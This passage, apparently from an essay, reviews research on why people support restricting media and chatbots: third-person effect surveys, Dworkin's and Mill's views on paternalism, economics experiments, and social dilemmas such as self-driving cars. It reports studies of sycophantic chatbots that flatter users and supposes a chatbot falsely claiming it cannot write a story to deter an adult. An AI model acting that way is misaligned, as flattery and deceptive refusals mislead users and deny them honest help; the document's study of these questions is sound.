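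The same model implies that, among people who gave an average rating for influence on others, those who felt more influenced themselves were slightly less supportive of regulation. That fits the original gap hypothesis better than the paper's own account of a shared threat. A simpler explanation may be that someone persuaded by a claim about COVID-19 is unlikely to want the government to ban it. The model also explained only 8 percent of the variation in support, so most of the variation had other causes.

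### Protecting others or disliking the content

If perceived harm to others predicts support for censorship, one possible explanation is that people support it to protect others, which researchers call the other-protection hypothesis. Zhang tested this against a different motive, that people want to censor what offends them.

Zhang first surveyed 544 students at the University of Hawai‘i. They rated how much pornography, portrayals of excessive drinking and media violence would offend them and other Americans, and how strongly they would support censoring each. The students expected others to be more offended than they would be themselves, but their own offense better predicted their support for censorship. Its estimated effect was 5 times as large as that of others' presumed offense for pornography, 2.2 times as large for drinking and 2.8 times as large for violence. The difference for drinking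 was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The second survey, of American adults recruited online, added questions about harm. Zhang asked how likely pornography was to make respondents, and most other Americans, sexually promiscuous. Zhang asked the same about beer commercials and binge drinking, and about graphic violence and violent behavior. The table shows which beliefs predicted support for censorship when Zhang put all four into the same regression along with age, sex and race. The pattern was the same for all three kinds of content.

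| Belief about the content | Did it predict support for censorship? |
|---|---|
| It offends me | Yes, most strongly |
| It harms others | Yes |
| It offends others | No |
| It harms me | No |

The two results on harm match what Chung and Moon found. The results on offense are the opposite, and offense to oneself was a stronger predictor than harm to others for all three kinds of content, even violence, where harm to others is the obvious worry. Leone found something similar in an earlier study, discussed by Zhang, in which people set minimum ages for watching films with sexual and violent scenes. People who found the scenes more offensive set higher limits, but people who expected more harm to others did not.

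So the other-protection hypothesis is at best incomplete. Many people who want content censored probably worry about its effect on others, but they also find the content unpleasant, and that seems to matter more. Most of them may not know how much each reason contributes. Zhang draws on the theory that moral judgments often come from quick intuitions, and describes research in which Americans and Brazilians judged acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much an act bothered people was a better predictor of wanting someone to intervene than whether they thought it had hurt anyone.

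Offense and support for censorship may also be two ways of expressing the same disapproval. If so, it isn't surprising that one predicts the other, and the comparison with perceived harm is a little unfair, because a person can expect a beer commercial to cause harm without disapproving of it but can hardly be offended by it without disapproving.

Other studies suggest more motives. One study in McLeod, Wise and Perryman's review found that when the Taiwanese government tried to suppress a video of a sex scandal, supporters of censorship were motivated more by wanting to punish the distributor than by wanting to protect the public. In an experiment reported in *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook* (2020), 368 American students saw different types of hate speech. They thought it influenced others more than themselves, but the effect they perceived on themselves significantly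 predicted their support for censoring it and their willingness to flag it. Hate speech can hurt its targets without persuading them, so some of these students may have wanted protection for themselves.

By contrast, an older study by McLeod and colleagues, *Behind the third-person effect*, found that paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship. This is consistent with people supporting censorship to protect others, but Zhang notes that later research on the question has had mixed results.

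The offense finding can also help a developer judge who is likely to be asking for a restriction. People who are offended by explicit stories probably won't want one for themselves, and many will want the chatbot to refuse other people too. These people want the same behavior for everyone, so they have no self-other asymmetry. If a hundred survey respondents favor refusing such requests, ninety of them might be people who would never make one. Survey support for a restriction therefore can't show how many people want a chatbot to treat them differently from the public.

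### Rules from governments and rules from companies

Most studies of older media ask about censorship but pay little attention to who would do the censoring. That distinction is hard to avoid with online services, because the company can remove content itself or a government can tell it what to do. In *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views*, Chung and Wihbey (2024) asked about both, using national surveys run in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico between April and September 2021, when misinformation on social media was a major political issue.

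They found that perceived influence on oneself and on others both helped predict support for rules, but in different ways for government regulation and for moderation by the platforms. Attitudes also differed somewhat between the four countries. Public support for "regulating" a service is therefore not a single quantity, and people who want a company to moderate more do not necessarily want a law that requires it.

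The surveys also asked how good people thought they and others were at spotting misinformation. Both beliefs helped explain the gap in perceived influence. Someone who thinks others can't recognize a false claim will also expect the claim to influence them. A developer could address this worry by making a chatbot's sources easier to check, without restricting what it says.

Support for government regulation can come from opposition to restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Concerns About Censorship Key Driver of US Opinions on Social Media Regulation* summarizes an American survey in which people who believed platforms were deliberately suppressing certain viewpoints were more supportive of government regulation. Some of these people presumably wanted the government to stop companies from removing posts. If a similar survey asked whether the government should regulate chatbots, people who think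 chatbots refuse too much and people who think they refuse too little could both say yes.

People in the same survey saw social media platforms as more beneficial to themselves than to society, and they thought harmful content influenced others more than themselves. These beliefs are compatible, since a user might value keeping in touch with friends on a platform while worrying about what strangers read there. But they could give her reasons both for and against a rule for the whole service, because the rule might reduce a benefit she enjoys to prevent a harm she expects to fall on others.

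### When the technology is ChatGPT

That conflict may help explain the results of a survey about ChatGPT. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 people across the United States. Respondents tended to think they would benefit more than others from ChatGPT's positive influence. They also thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently.

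People with a larger gap in perceived ability were less supportive of government regulation. Under the older pattern, they would have been more supportive, since they thought others would handle the technology worse. They were, however, more supportive of programs to teach people to use the technology well, as were people who saw a larger gap in its positive influence.

One possible reason is that a government rule about ChatGPT would also apply to the respondent, who thinks she uses it well and gains more from it than most people do, so she could lose something she values. Someone offended by pornography loses nothing they value if the government bans it. A literacy program would improve other people's use of ChatGPT without affecting the respondent's own.

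Researchers could test whether people who consider themselves unusually capable object less to a restriction they can switch off, as this explanation predicts. If they would accept a cautious default they could change but reject a fixed limit, their opposition to regulation would be partly about keeping their own access. If they rejected both, they might simply dislike restrictions or have little faith in the government.

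But the difference-score problem could also produce the result. For example, three imaginary people might rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, the ability to use ChatGPT well.

| Respondent | Own ability | Others' ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts nobody with it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Trusts almost everybody | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Trusts mainly herself | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who trusts nobody with ChatGPT and someone who trusts almost everybody have nearly the same gap between their ratings of themselves and others, but the first has reason to support regulation and the second has reason to oppose it. If the people who most want ChatGPT regulated trust nobody with it, including themselves, they have no gap. Larger gaps would then go with less support for regulation even if nobody had considered what they would personally lose under a rule. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look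 at the ratings for self and others separately, as Chung and Moon recommended for censorship.

People's confidence in their own ability doesn't reliably show who needs less protection. Chung and colleagues found that the gap in perceived ability depended on how much respondents thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. Some of the confident users may still have been right, because factual knowledge about a chatbot isn't the same as skill in using it. But a developer that relaxed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be an expert would be relying mostly on users' opinions of themselves.

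The contrast with pornography also makes it risky to apply forty years of censorship research directly to AI. The older studies were mostly about content that respondents could do without, whereas people can easily see a chatbot as a tool they need. An explicit story from a chatbot probably resembles the older cases more than help with a spreadsheet does, but a question about "regulating ChatGPT" covers both.

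### What one round of questions can show about cause

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys that each person answered only once. Such surveys can show that people who expect more harm to others also want more restrictions, but not that the expectation is the reason. McLeod, Wise and Perryman observe that researchers have often assumed a causal relationship here without testing it.

Support for restrictions could instead lead people to say that others are harmed. Someone who already wants explicit stories banned may cite harm to others when a researcher asks about the stories, because it is a more respectable reason than disgust. It would also be awkward to say that the stories harm nobody and then ask for a ban later in the same survey.

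Something else could also produce both answers. Suppose that 100 religious respondents rate the harm to others at 6 out of 7 and their support for a ban at 6, while 100 secular respondents rate both at 2. Across all 200 people, the two ratings would match perfectly. But if the religious respondents object to the stories on principle, good evidence that the stories are harmless might lower their harm rating to 2 and leave their support for a ban at 6. Zhang's regressions controlled for age, sex and race, but other differences, such as religion or politics, could still explain part of the results.

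Experiments can rule out these possibilities because researchers randomly assign the information each participant receives. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) ran such an experiment with 1,985 Americans in June 2024. One group learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, such as deepfakes (fabricated recordings that imitate real people). Others learned about using AI to run campaigns or reach voters, and a control group received no information. Learning about deception increased support for stricter AI regulation, including an outright ban on developing AI.

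This is much better evidence of a cause, but it doesn't show that the cause was a belief that other people are vulnerable. Jungherr and colleagues think that deception provokes people because it violates a norm. A voter can want rules against deepfakes because faking a candidate's voice is dishonest, even if she expects nobody to fall for it. In another experiment, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, they found no significant loss of favorability for parties that used AI deceptively, even among their opponents. The information seems to have turned people against the technology more than against the parties that misused it.

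A ban on AI development would also be far broader than the problem that prompted the demand for it. A law against impersonating candidates would address deepfakes directly, whereas a ban on development would also affect medical research and homework help. Developers and legislators who see support for restrictions jump after a scandal may learn little about which restriction people would choose if they could compare several.

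A more direct test would change only people's beliefs about others. Researchers could give a random half of their participants accurate figures on how often political conversations with a chatbot change users' minds, and check whether the figures altered their estimates of its influence on others. They could then ask all participants what the chatbot should do for them and what it should do for all users. If the estimates fell but participants still wanted the chatbot to refuse everyone else, the estimates probably weren't their main reason.

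## Paternalism: restricting others for their own good

A person can accurately understand how a chatbot affects other people and still want it to refuse them. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot until three every morning. He knows that it is a program, enjoys the conversations and accepts that he will be tired at work. Someone else might want the chatbot to cut him off because she thinks he would be better off asleep. She can disagree with his choice without thinking he is gullible or careless.

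Her attitude is an example of paternalism, which means limiting or steering a person's choices for their own good without their consent. People often use the word as an accusation, but something can be paternalistic without being wrong.

### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, one person acts paternalistically toward another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

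- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

A midnight cutoff on a companion chatbot can meet all three conditions for paternalism. It does so if it ends a conversation the user wants to continue, he never agreed to it, and the developer added it only to get him to sleep. If he had turned on the cutoff himself, the second condition would not be met. If the developer had added it to save money on computing, the third would not be met, even though he would lose the same conversation.

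Dworkin considers the interference condition the trickiest. In one of his examples, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's best interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the child has lost.

A company that declines to write explicit fiction is in a similar position to a novelist who turns down a commission. The novelist doesn't restrict the customer's liberty, and a customer of one AI company can try another. The comparison gets weaker as the alternatives get worse, and it fails if a law requires every company to refuse. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader condition for paternalism, under which interfering with someone's decision-making is enough. If a chatbot falsely told an adult that it couldn't write such a story, to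 make him lose interest, that would count as interference no matter how many competitors he could turn to.

The word "only" in the condition about motive is also a problem, as Dworkin acknowledges, because people often act for several reasons. The objections to OpenAI's adult mode, for example, concerned both adults and minors. One way to tell whether a restriction is paternalistic is to imagine the other reasons gone. If a company had a perfect age check and still refused adults such a mode for fear that they would become too attached, its refusal would be paternalistic.

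### Other reasons for the same refusal

The table gives six reasons that a developer might have for making a chatbot refuse to write an explicit story.

| Reason for refusing | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| The reader will spend hours on such stories and end up lonelier | Paternalism about welfare |
| The stories will corrupt the reader's character, which is bad for him | Moral paternalism |
| Such stories are degrading, even if they harm nobody | Legal moralism |
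| The story is about the reader's coworker, and he might send it around the office | Preventing harm to others |
| The reader might be 13 | Protecting children |
| The reader asked last week for the chatbot to refuse him | Binding oneself |

Legal moralism is the view that the law may prohibit some conduct simply because it is wrong or degrading. Dworkin's example is dwarf tossing, a barroom contest in which people throw a paid volunteer in a helmet as far as they can. Someone could want to ban it without believing that it injures or corrupts the volunteer. Zhang found that people's own offense predicts their support for censorship better than the harm they expect, which suggests that some of that support is closer to legal moralism than to paternalism.

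When a rule restricts one group to protect another, it can be hard to tell whether it is paternalistic or prevents harm to others. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers, who harm their customers. But if the customers know the risks and buy cigarettes anyway, the ban is for their own good, which Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism. A ban on air pollution is different because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the pollution. If an AI company forbids businesses to build clingy companion apps on its models, the rule restricts only the businesses, but it is still paternalistic if its purpose is to protect adults who know what the apps are like and want them.

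Restricting a child for the child's own good also fits Dworkin's definition, but it is much easier to justify. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the burden of proof falls on whoever opposes restricting a child, but on whoever wants to restrict an adult of sound mind. A developer can therefore learn little about how to treat adults from broad support for restricting teenagers.

People who restrict themselves consented to the restriction when they set it. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) point out that such rigid strategies are impractical for food, drink, drugs and information. Someone who talks to a chatbot too late at night can't simply delete it if she needs it for work, but she could set a limit on evening conversations. If she wants to break that limit at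 midnight, a developer that enforces it is following her earlier choice over her present one, which is easier to defend than following its own opinion about when she should sleep.

### Correcting a mistake or overriding a choice

Soft paternalists think that interfering with people for their own good is justified only if they aren't choosing knowingly and voluntarily, or to find out whether they are. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes justified even when people are choosing knowingly and voluntarily. In the standard example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because, in Dworkin's telling, he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back until she learned whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to cross, she would have to let him, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

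*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes a soft paternalist rule proposed by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The rule allows the state to prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is.

Chatbots rarely face Mill's bridge problem, because they can nearly always warn the user in a language the user understands. If someone asks for help planning a ten-day fast, a chatbot can explain the dangers and ask about medical conditions before deciding whether to help. But it usually can't check the answers, or tell whether the user is drunk, in a crisis or 13 years old. A refusal might therefore come from hard paternalism, or from a soft paternalist's doubts about who is asking.

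Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. Weak paternalism, in his terms, allows interference only when people's choices are likely to defeat their own goals. It would justify restraining a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he believes in being spontaneous. Strong paternalism would also allow interference when the goals are mistaken or irrational. A user who fasts to get healthier may have chosen a bad means, but one who fasts as a religious discipline may be getting exactly what she wants.

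### Who restricts others, and why

Economists have studied paternalism by giving people the power to restrict a stranger's choices. They also write of "hard" and "soft" paternalism, but they use "hard" for removing an option and "soft" for only informing or advising someone.

For *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) recruited 303 people in Cologne, Germany, to decide which options a later participant could choose from. The options differed in how much they paid that day and how much they paid six months later. In one set, the options were €15 in six months, €2 now plus €12 in six months, or €4 now plus €2 in six months. The most impatient choice paid €9 less in total than the most patient one.

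The design ruled out several motives other than paternalism. The people setting the options gained nothing from their decisions. They could send advice, so they didn't have to remove an option to express disapproval. Removing one also couldn't spare anyone the struggle against temptation, because the later participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

On average, people removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time, the middle one 11.6 percent and the most patient one 5.1 percent. About 45 percent consistently required some minimum of patience, while 38 percent never removed anything. When people imposed a restriction, they said it made the other person better off in 65 percent of cases, but worse off in about a quarter.

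People seem to have imposed these restrictions because they disapproved of impatience itself. If they had wanted to protect others from the lure of immediate cash, delaying all the payments by a week should have made them restrict less. Instead they restricted slightly more, though the difference was small enough to be chance. They also took the other person's feelings into account, and were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and regretful than with people who described themselves as impatient and happy about it.

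Ambuehl and colleagues then compared two ways people might draw on themselves when deciding how to restrict others. They might project their mistakes, assuming that others share their weaknesses, so an impatient person would try to save others from impatience. Or they might project their ideals, so a patient person would want everyone else to be patient too. The results supported the second account. Among people who restricted anyone at least once, the most patient allowed others about €1 less in immediate cash than the least patient did.

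The same pattern appeared when participants gave their opinions on Swiss taxes, which they wouldn't have to pay. Smokers supported a higher tobacco tax less than nonsmokers did, by 0.88 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and people who binge drank more often supported a higher alcohol tax less. If this carries over to AI, the people who most want to limit companion chatbots will tend to be those who have no use for one, rather than heavy users who know the dangers firsthand.

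It also means much paternalism may involve no difference between what people want for themselves and what they want for others. The patient participants wanted patience for everyone, including themselves, just as people offended by explicit stories may want a chatbot to refuse everyone.

People also misjudged how many others they were restricting. Patient people assumed that others were patient too, so they expected strict limits to affect few people. Among those who imposed restrictions, 29.5 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated how often their limits would constrain others, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter. Telling participants how others had chosen did not reduce this bias. Someone with no interest in companion chatbots may similarly underestimate how many people would miss them.

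These were mostly small decisions about money by students, and many people praise patience as a virtue. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much broader group, more than 14,000 Americans, on a different kind of choice. Each participant, called a spectator, could intervene in a stranger's choice between a safe bonus of $4 and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The stranger was mistaken about the odds and was going to take the gamble. Spectators knew that with the correct odds the stranger would prefer the safe $4.

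Some spectators could take the choice away and give the stranger the safe bonus. Others could tell the stranger the correct odds. Both interventions led to the same payment, but in the first study only about a third of spectators took the choice away, while about 87 percent gave the information. It made little difference whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds or received false information. Republicans and other participants made very similar decisions.

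Taking away the stranger's choice would count as what philosophers call soft paternalism, because the stranger was acting on a false belief and would have welcomed the result. Most spectators who could do this still declined, even though they had no way to inform the stranger instead. They might have been more willing to stop someone from crossing a damaged bridge than to intervene over $4.

Respect for the stranger's freedom explains only some of their reluctance. In a second study, some spectators had to pick a bonus for the stranger, and about 70 percent picked the safe $4. The rest picked the gamble, knowing that the stranger would have preferred the $4. They may have noticed that the gamble paid $5 on average or liked gambling themselves.

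Bartling and colleagues use these figures to estimate how many people hold each view. About 35 percent of spectators in the second study took the choice away. If 70 percent thought the safe bonus was better for the stranger, then roughly another 35 percent agreed but wouldn't impose it. Bartling and colleagues call this group, an estimated 34.4 percent of spectators, libertarian paternalists. They classify 52.9 percent as welfarists, who care only about how well the stranger does. That includes the 35 percent who took the choice away and another 17.5 percent who opposed both interventions because, on this interpretation, they thought the gamble was better.

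The large difference between the two interventions suggests that a chatbot that warns users and then helps them will have much wider support than one that refuses. But the spectators, unlike developers, knew what the stranger would want if properly informed.

### Nudges for oneself and for others

Giving people information is one example of a nudge, a change in how people encounter their options that forbids none of them and doesn't significantly change their economic incentives. Another is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. A chatbot's default or a reminder to take a break can also work as a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, call their approach libertarian paternalism. Dworkin doubts that it is paternalism. A warning on a cigarette pack doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty, and he thinks "benevolence" would describe the approach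 just as well. Under a definition of paternalism that includes steering people as well as limiting them, the pension default would still count if its designers relied on employees' inertia.

Bang, Shu and Weber (2018) ran two experiments on how people react when they learn how a nudge works. Participants tended to think a nudge would work better on someone else than on themselves, according to a summary in the UCLA Anderson Review. They were more accepting of nudges they expected to work, whether on themselves or on others. Learning about a nudge's design did not make them less accepting of it, and they cared more about the designer's intentions than about who the designer was.

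Someone might support break reminders for companion chatbots because she thinks other users need them, while expecting to ignore her own. This resembles third-person perception, but the consequences are milder than with a ban. She can dismiss a reminder with one click, so she has little reason to oppose it even if she thinks it useless for herself.

Her support is also weak evidence that the reminder is a good idea. Nudges of this kind are supposed to make people better off *as judged by themselves*, unlike nudges that protect other people, for instance from second-hand smoke. The public has an obvious interest in second-hand smoke, but when pubs use smaller glasses to help customers drink less, the customers' opinion matters most. Bartling and colleagues cite surveys in which majorities in various countries approve of a broad range of soft interventions, but a respondent can approve of a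 policy while thinking of its effect on other people.

Approval of a nudge also depends on whether people share its goal. Dworkin describes experiments in which respondents on the political left usually supported a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when the example served a conservative one. Respondents on the right did the opposite. When people object that a nudge is manipulative, they may be objecting to its purpose.

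### Would a candid chatbot be paternalistic?

Flattery is a difficult case for the definition, because people may choose it in the moment and still prefer honesty when they think about it. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with users and validate them even when disagreement would serve them better.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

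In the PRISM survey, by contrast, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49 percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, more than for any other value, when they described how an AI should behave.

The two figures come from different people, so they don't show that people ask for truth and then choose flattery. Even if they described the same 100 people, as few as 4 might have done both, because 49 and 55 add up to 104. Someone who has good reasons to leave her job may also want encouragement that is honest, so the choice wasn't between truth and falsehood. PRISM respondents also meant different things by truthfulness, including citing sources, relying on experts and stating unpopular views.

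Naveed and Fain (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave the same AI model different instructions and tested how well it stuck to correct answers when a user kept pushing for wrong ones. Its accuracy was 81.9 percent when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 percent with no special instructions, and 8.7 percent when they told it to agree as much as possible. About 400 people then each used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss politics or get feedback on emails. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the one with no special instructions.

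This doesn't show that users want as much flattery as possible, because Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. But they also found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. A developer who wants to impose candor for users' own good needs evidence that it helps them, and the study found no such evidence on this task.

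The evidence of harm from flattery is stronger for personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small, and the conversations covered topics where uncritical support was especially risky. But a user who picks a favorite chatbot after a few messages can't see an effect like this.

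Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither a person's choice nor their stated wish should automatically count as a genuine preference. People often respond without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever is on their mind. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. Answers that don't reflect genuine preferences can affect what a model learns. In one dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

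People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make a total of 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices depended mostly on how much effort an email would take to write. Rules based on their stated priorities predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, compared with 61.3 percent for rules based on their behavior.

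Lai and colleagues conclude that developers should learn from what people do rather than from surveys. That may be good advice for deciding when to offer help with an email, where the aim is to predict what people will pick. It works less well for flattery, because people can agree that many users will pick the flattering chatbot and still disagree about whether that is good for them.

Researchers could better test what users endorse by letting them try both styles for several weeks, showing them the research findings on each, and then asking them to set their own default for the following month. They could ask again later in different words. If people still chose candor, it would be hard to argue that they only say they want it because it sounds good.

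If users endorsed candor in general, a candid default would barely count as paternalism. They could change it by asking, so it would hardly limit their liberty, and it would serve their own goals rather than the developer's. Similarly, a patient who tells her doctor not to soften bad news can't call it paternalism when the doctor is frank. Still, endorsing candor in general isn't the same as consenting to every blunt answer.

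Flattery can fit Dworkin's definition better than candor does. His examples of possible paternalism include a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's lack of philosophical ability. A chatbot that praises a weak short story to spare the writer's feelings does much the same thing. The writer loses information she needs to decide whether to revise the story, she hasn't agreed to that, and the developer may sincerely think she is better off. If the developer uses praise to keep her coming back, it isn't acting for her good, so it isn't being paternalistic.

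Candor becomes paternalistic when it overrides what a user knowingly asks for. Someone who has to give a wedding speech in ten minutes may ask only for encouragement. If the chatbot lists the speech's weaknesses anyway, because honest feedback is good for her, it treats her as unable to judge what she needs. A fixed limit on flattery would be paternalistic toward every user who asked for encouragement, unless the developer had another reason for it, such as a general objection to building a model that lies. Candor seems better as a default that users can override. Many PRISM respondents distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request.

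### Mill's argument from self-knowledge

Mill opposed compelling adults for their own benefit. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", he wrote in a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012). One of his arguments, which Pope lists among the objections to hard paternalism as the "best judge argument", goes roughly like this:

1. An adult cares more about how her own life goes than almost anybody else does.
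2. She knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can.
3. An outsider who interferes must therefore rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not apply to her.
4. So interference for her own good will usually do more harm than good, and others should leave the decision to her.

The experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues supports the third premise. People who restricted strangers relied on their own ideals and on mistaken guesses about what the strangers would choose. Information about others' choices didn't correct those guesses. A developer has far more data than the participants had, but its employees could make the same mistake about users who are unlike them.

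The findings on email count only partly against the second premise. Participants misjudged why they wanted help, but they may still have been right that they wanted it. Mill's argument also requires only that people know themselves better than whoever would decide for them.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion covers only what "usually" happens. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also titled *Paternalism*, argues that such reasoning creates a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. If someone could reliably identify when interference helps, the argument would give no reason to hold back then. Mill had another argument that doesn't depend on people choosing well. He thought a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", so choosing for oneself has value even when the choice is poor.

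AI products raise a different difficulty. Mill compares a person who decides for herself with an outsider who decides for her, but a chatbot's developer has already influenced the user's choice, often by training the model on people's immediate reactions. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that raters can favor answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful. A model trained on such ratings may learn to give people what they approve of in the moment, whether or not they would endorse it later. The second premise is also weaker if the developer knows better than the user which replies will keep her talking.

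But this reply doesn't show that the developer is a better judge of the user's good than she is. The developer can know what will keep her talking without knowing what will make her life go well, and by the first premise it cares about her life less than she does. It may also profit when she stays. Mill's reasoning therefore supports giving her more control when she can think about what she wants, rather than treating every click as her considered decision.

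The reply also needs a limit, because novels and desserts appeal to momentary desires too. Dworkin mentions a possible test for nudges that would provide one. Under this test, a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if, on learning about it, she would reject it and it would stop affecting her choices. Applying the test to flattery would mean telling users that the chatbot affirms nearly everyone and seeing whether they switch to another style. Those who switch had been choosing under an influence they didn't accept, while those who stay are making the kind of choice that Mill wanted to protect.

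None of the studies described here included this test. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their experiment that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, but their participants didn't know which chatbot was which. The researchers suggest that future studies try labels and warnings.

The test also misses some of the people who most need help. A man might learn exactly how a companion chatbot keeps him talking, wish that it didn't, and still be using it at three in the morning. More information wouldn't help him. A cutoff that he sets in the afternoon and can't lift until the next day might, and he would have consented to it.

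## When one user's gain is another person's cost

The man who talks to his companion chatbot until three in the morning mostly affects himself, but an applicant who has a chatbot send out 200 job applications also affects the other applicants and the employers who have to read all 200. These effects on others are externalities, which are harms or benefits that one person's use of a system creates for people who did not choose it.

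Someone may want such a tool for herself and a limit on it for everyone because she understands the incentives. She need not think that others are gullible or careless, or want to restrict them for their own good.

### How everyone can end up worse off

Suppose 11 people can each use an AI assistant that favors its user. Each person who uses it gains 3 units of well-being but makes the other ten lose 0.5 each, or 5 in total. When k of the others use it, a person ends up with 3 − 0.5k if they use it too and −0.5k if they don't.

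| Others who use it | Result for someone who uses it | Result for someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | −2 | −5 |

Using the assistant is better by 3 in every row. But if all 11 people use it, everyone ends up at −2, whereas everyone would be at 0 if nobody used it. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by choosing an option that leaves everyone worse off when all choose it.

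The assistant would look like a success at first, because the first few users come out ahead. Once eight people use it, even the users are worse off than if it had never existed. The last person without it is at −5 and would move to −2 by joining in, so she has good reason to use it even though she would prefer that nobody did.

If a researcher asked her the two questions, she could say that the assistant should favor her when she uses it and that assistants in general should favor nobody. Neither answer rests on a mistake, so better information about other users wouldn't make her answers match. An adjustable setting wouldn't help either, because everyone would turn it on. Under a fixed limit, she would give up a gain of 3 but avoid a loss of 5. The people in the ChatGPT survey who opposed regulation may have feared losing something they valued. In a social dilemma, though, a person can value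 her own access and still be better off when everyone loses it.

Not every externality creates a dilemma. If each use reduced the others' combined payoff by 2 instead of 5, everyone would end up at 1 when all used the assistant, and a ban would make them worse off. Who can use the assistant also matters. If the loss is 5 but only three of the 11 people can afford the assistant, each of those three ends up at 2 and the other eight at −1.5. The three users would lose from a ban, so they have no selfish reason to support one.

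A developer that trains a model on its users' choices collects plenty of evidence about how the model's answers benefit users but almost none about how they harm other people, because those people aren't the ones comparing answers.

### Self-driving cars

The best-known evidence of this kind of conflict concerns self-driving cars. In an emergency, a car might be able to avoid hitting several pedestrians only by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about such cases.

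In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

People were less enthusiastic about buying such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would minimize casualties and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Participants still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. Their reluctance needn't have been selfish, since many people think they owe more to their own child than to a stranger.

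The fourth survey came closest to asking separately about oneself and others. Participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and then by how likely they were to buy a car that did. Programming that would kill the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for a car the participants would buy themselves.

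To see why this could be a social dilemma, imagine a city of a million people who all ride in cars and walk equally often. Each year, cars there face 100 emergencies, far more than in any real city, and each emergency will kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, 1,000 pedestrians die, so each resident's annual risk is 1 in 1,000. If every car minimizes casualties, 100 passengers die, and each resident's risk falls to 1 in 10,000. But whatever other people buy, a resident is safer buying a protective car for herself, because it removes her risk as a passenger, while her risk as a pedestrian depends on their cars.

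Participants also disliked the usual solution to a social dilemma, which is a rule that binds everybody. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimize casualties.

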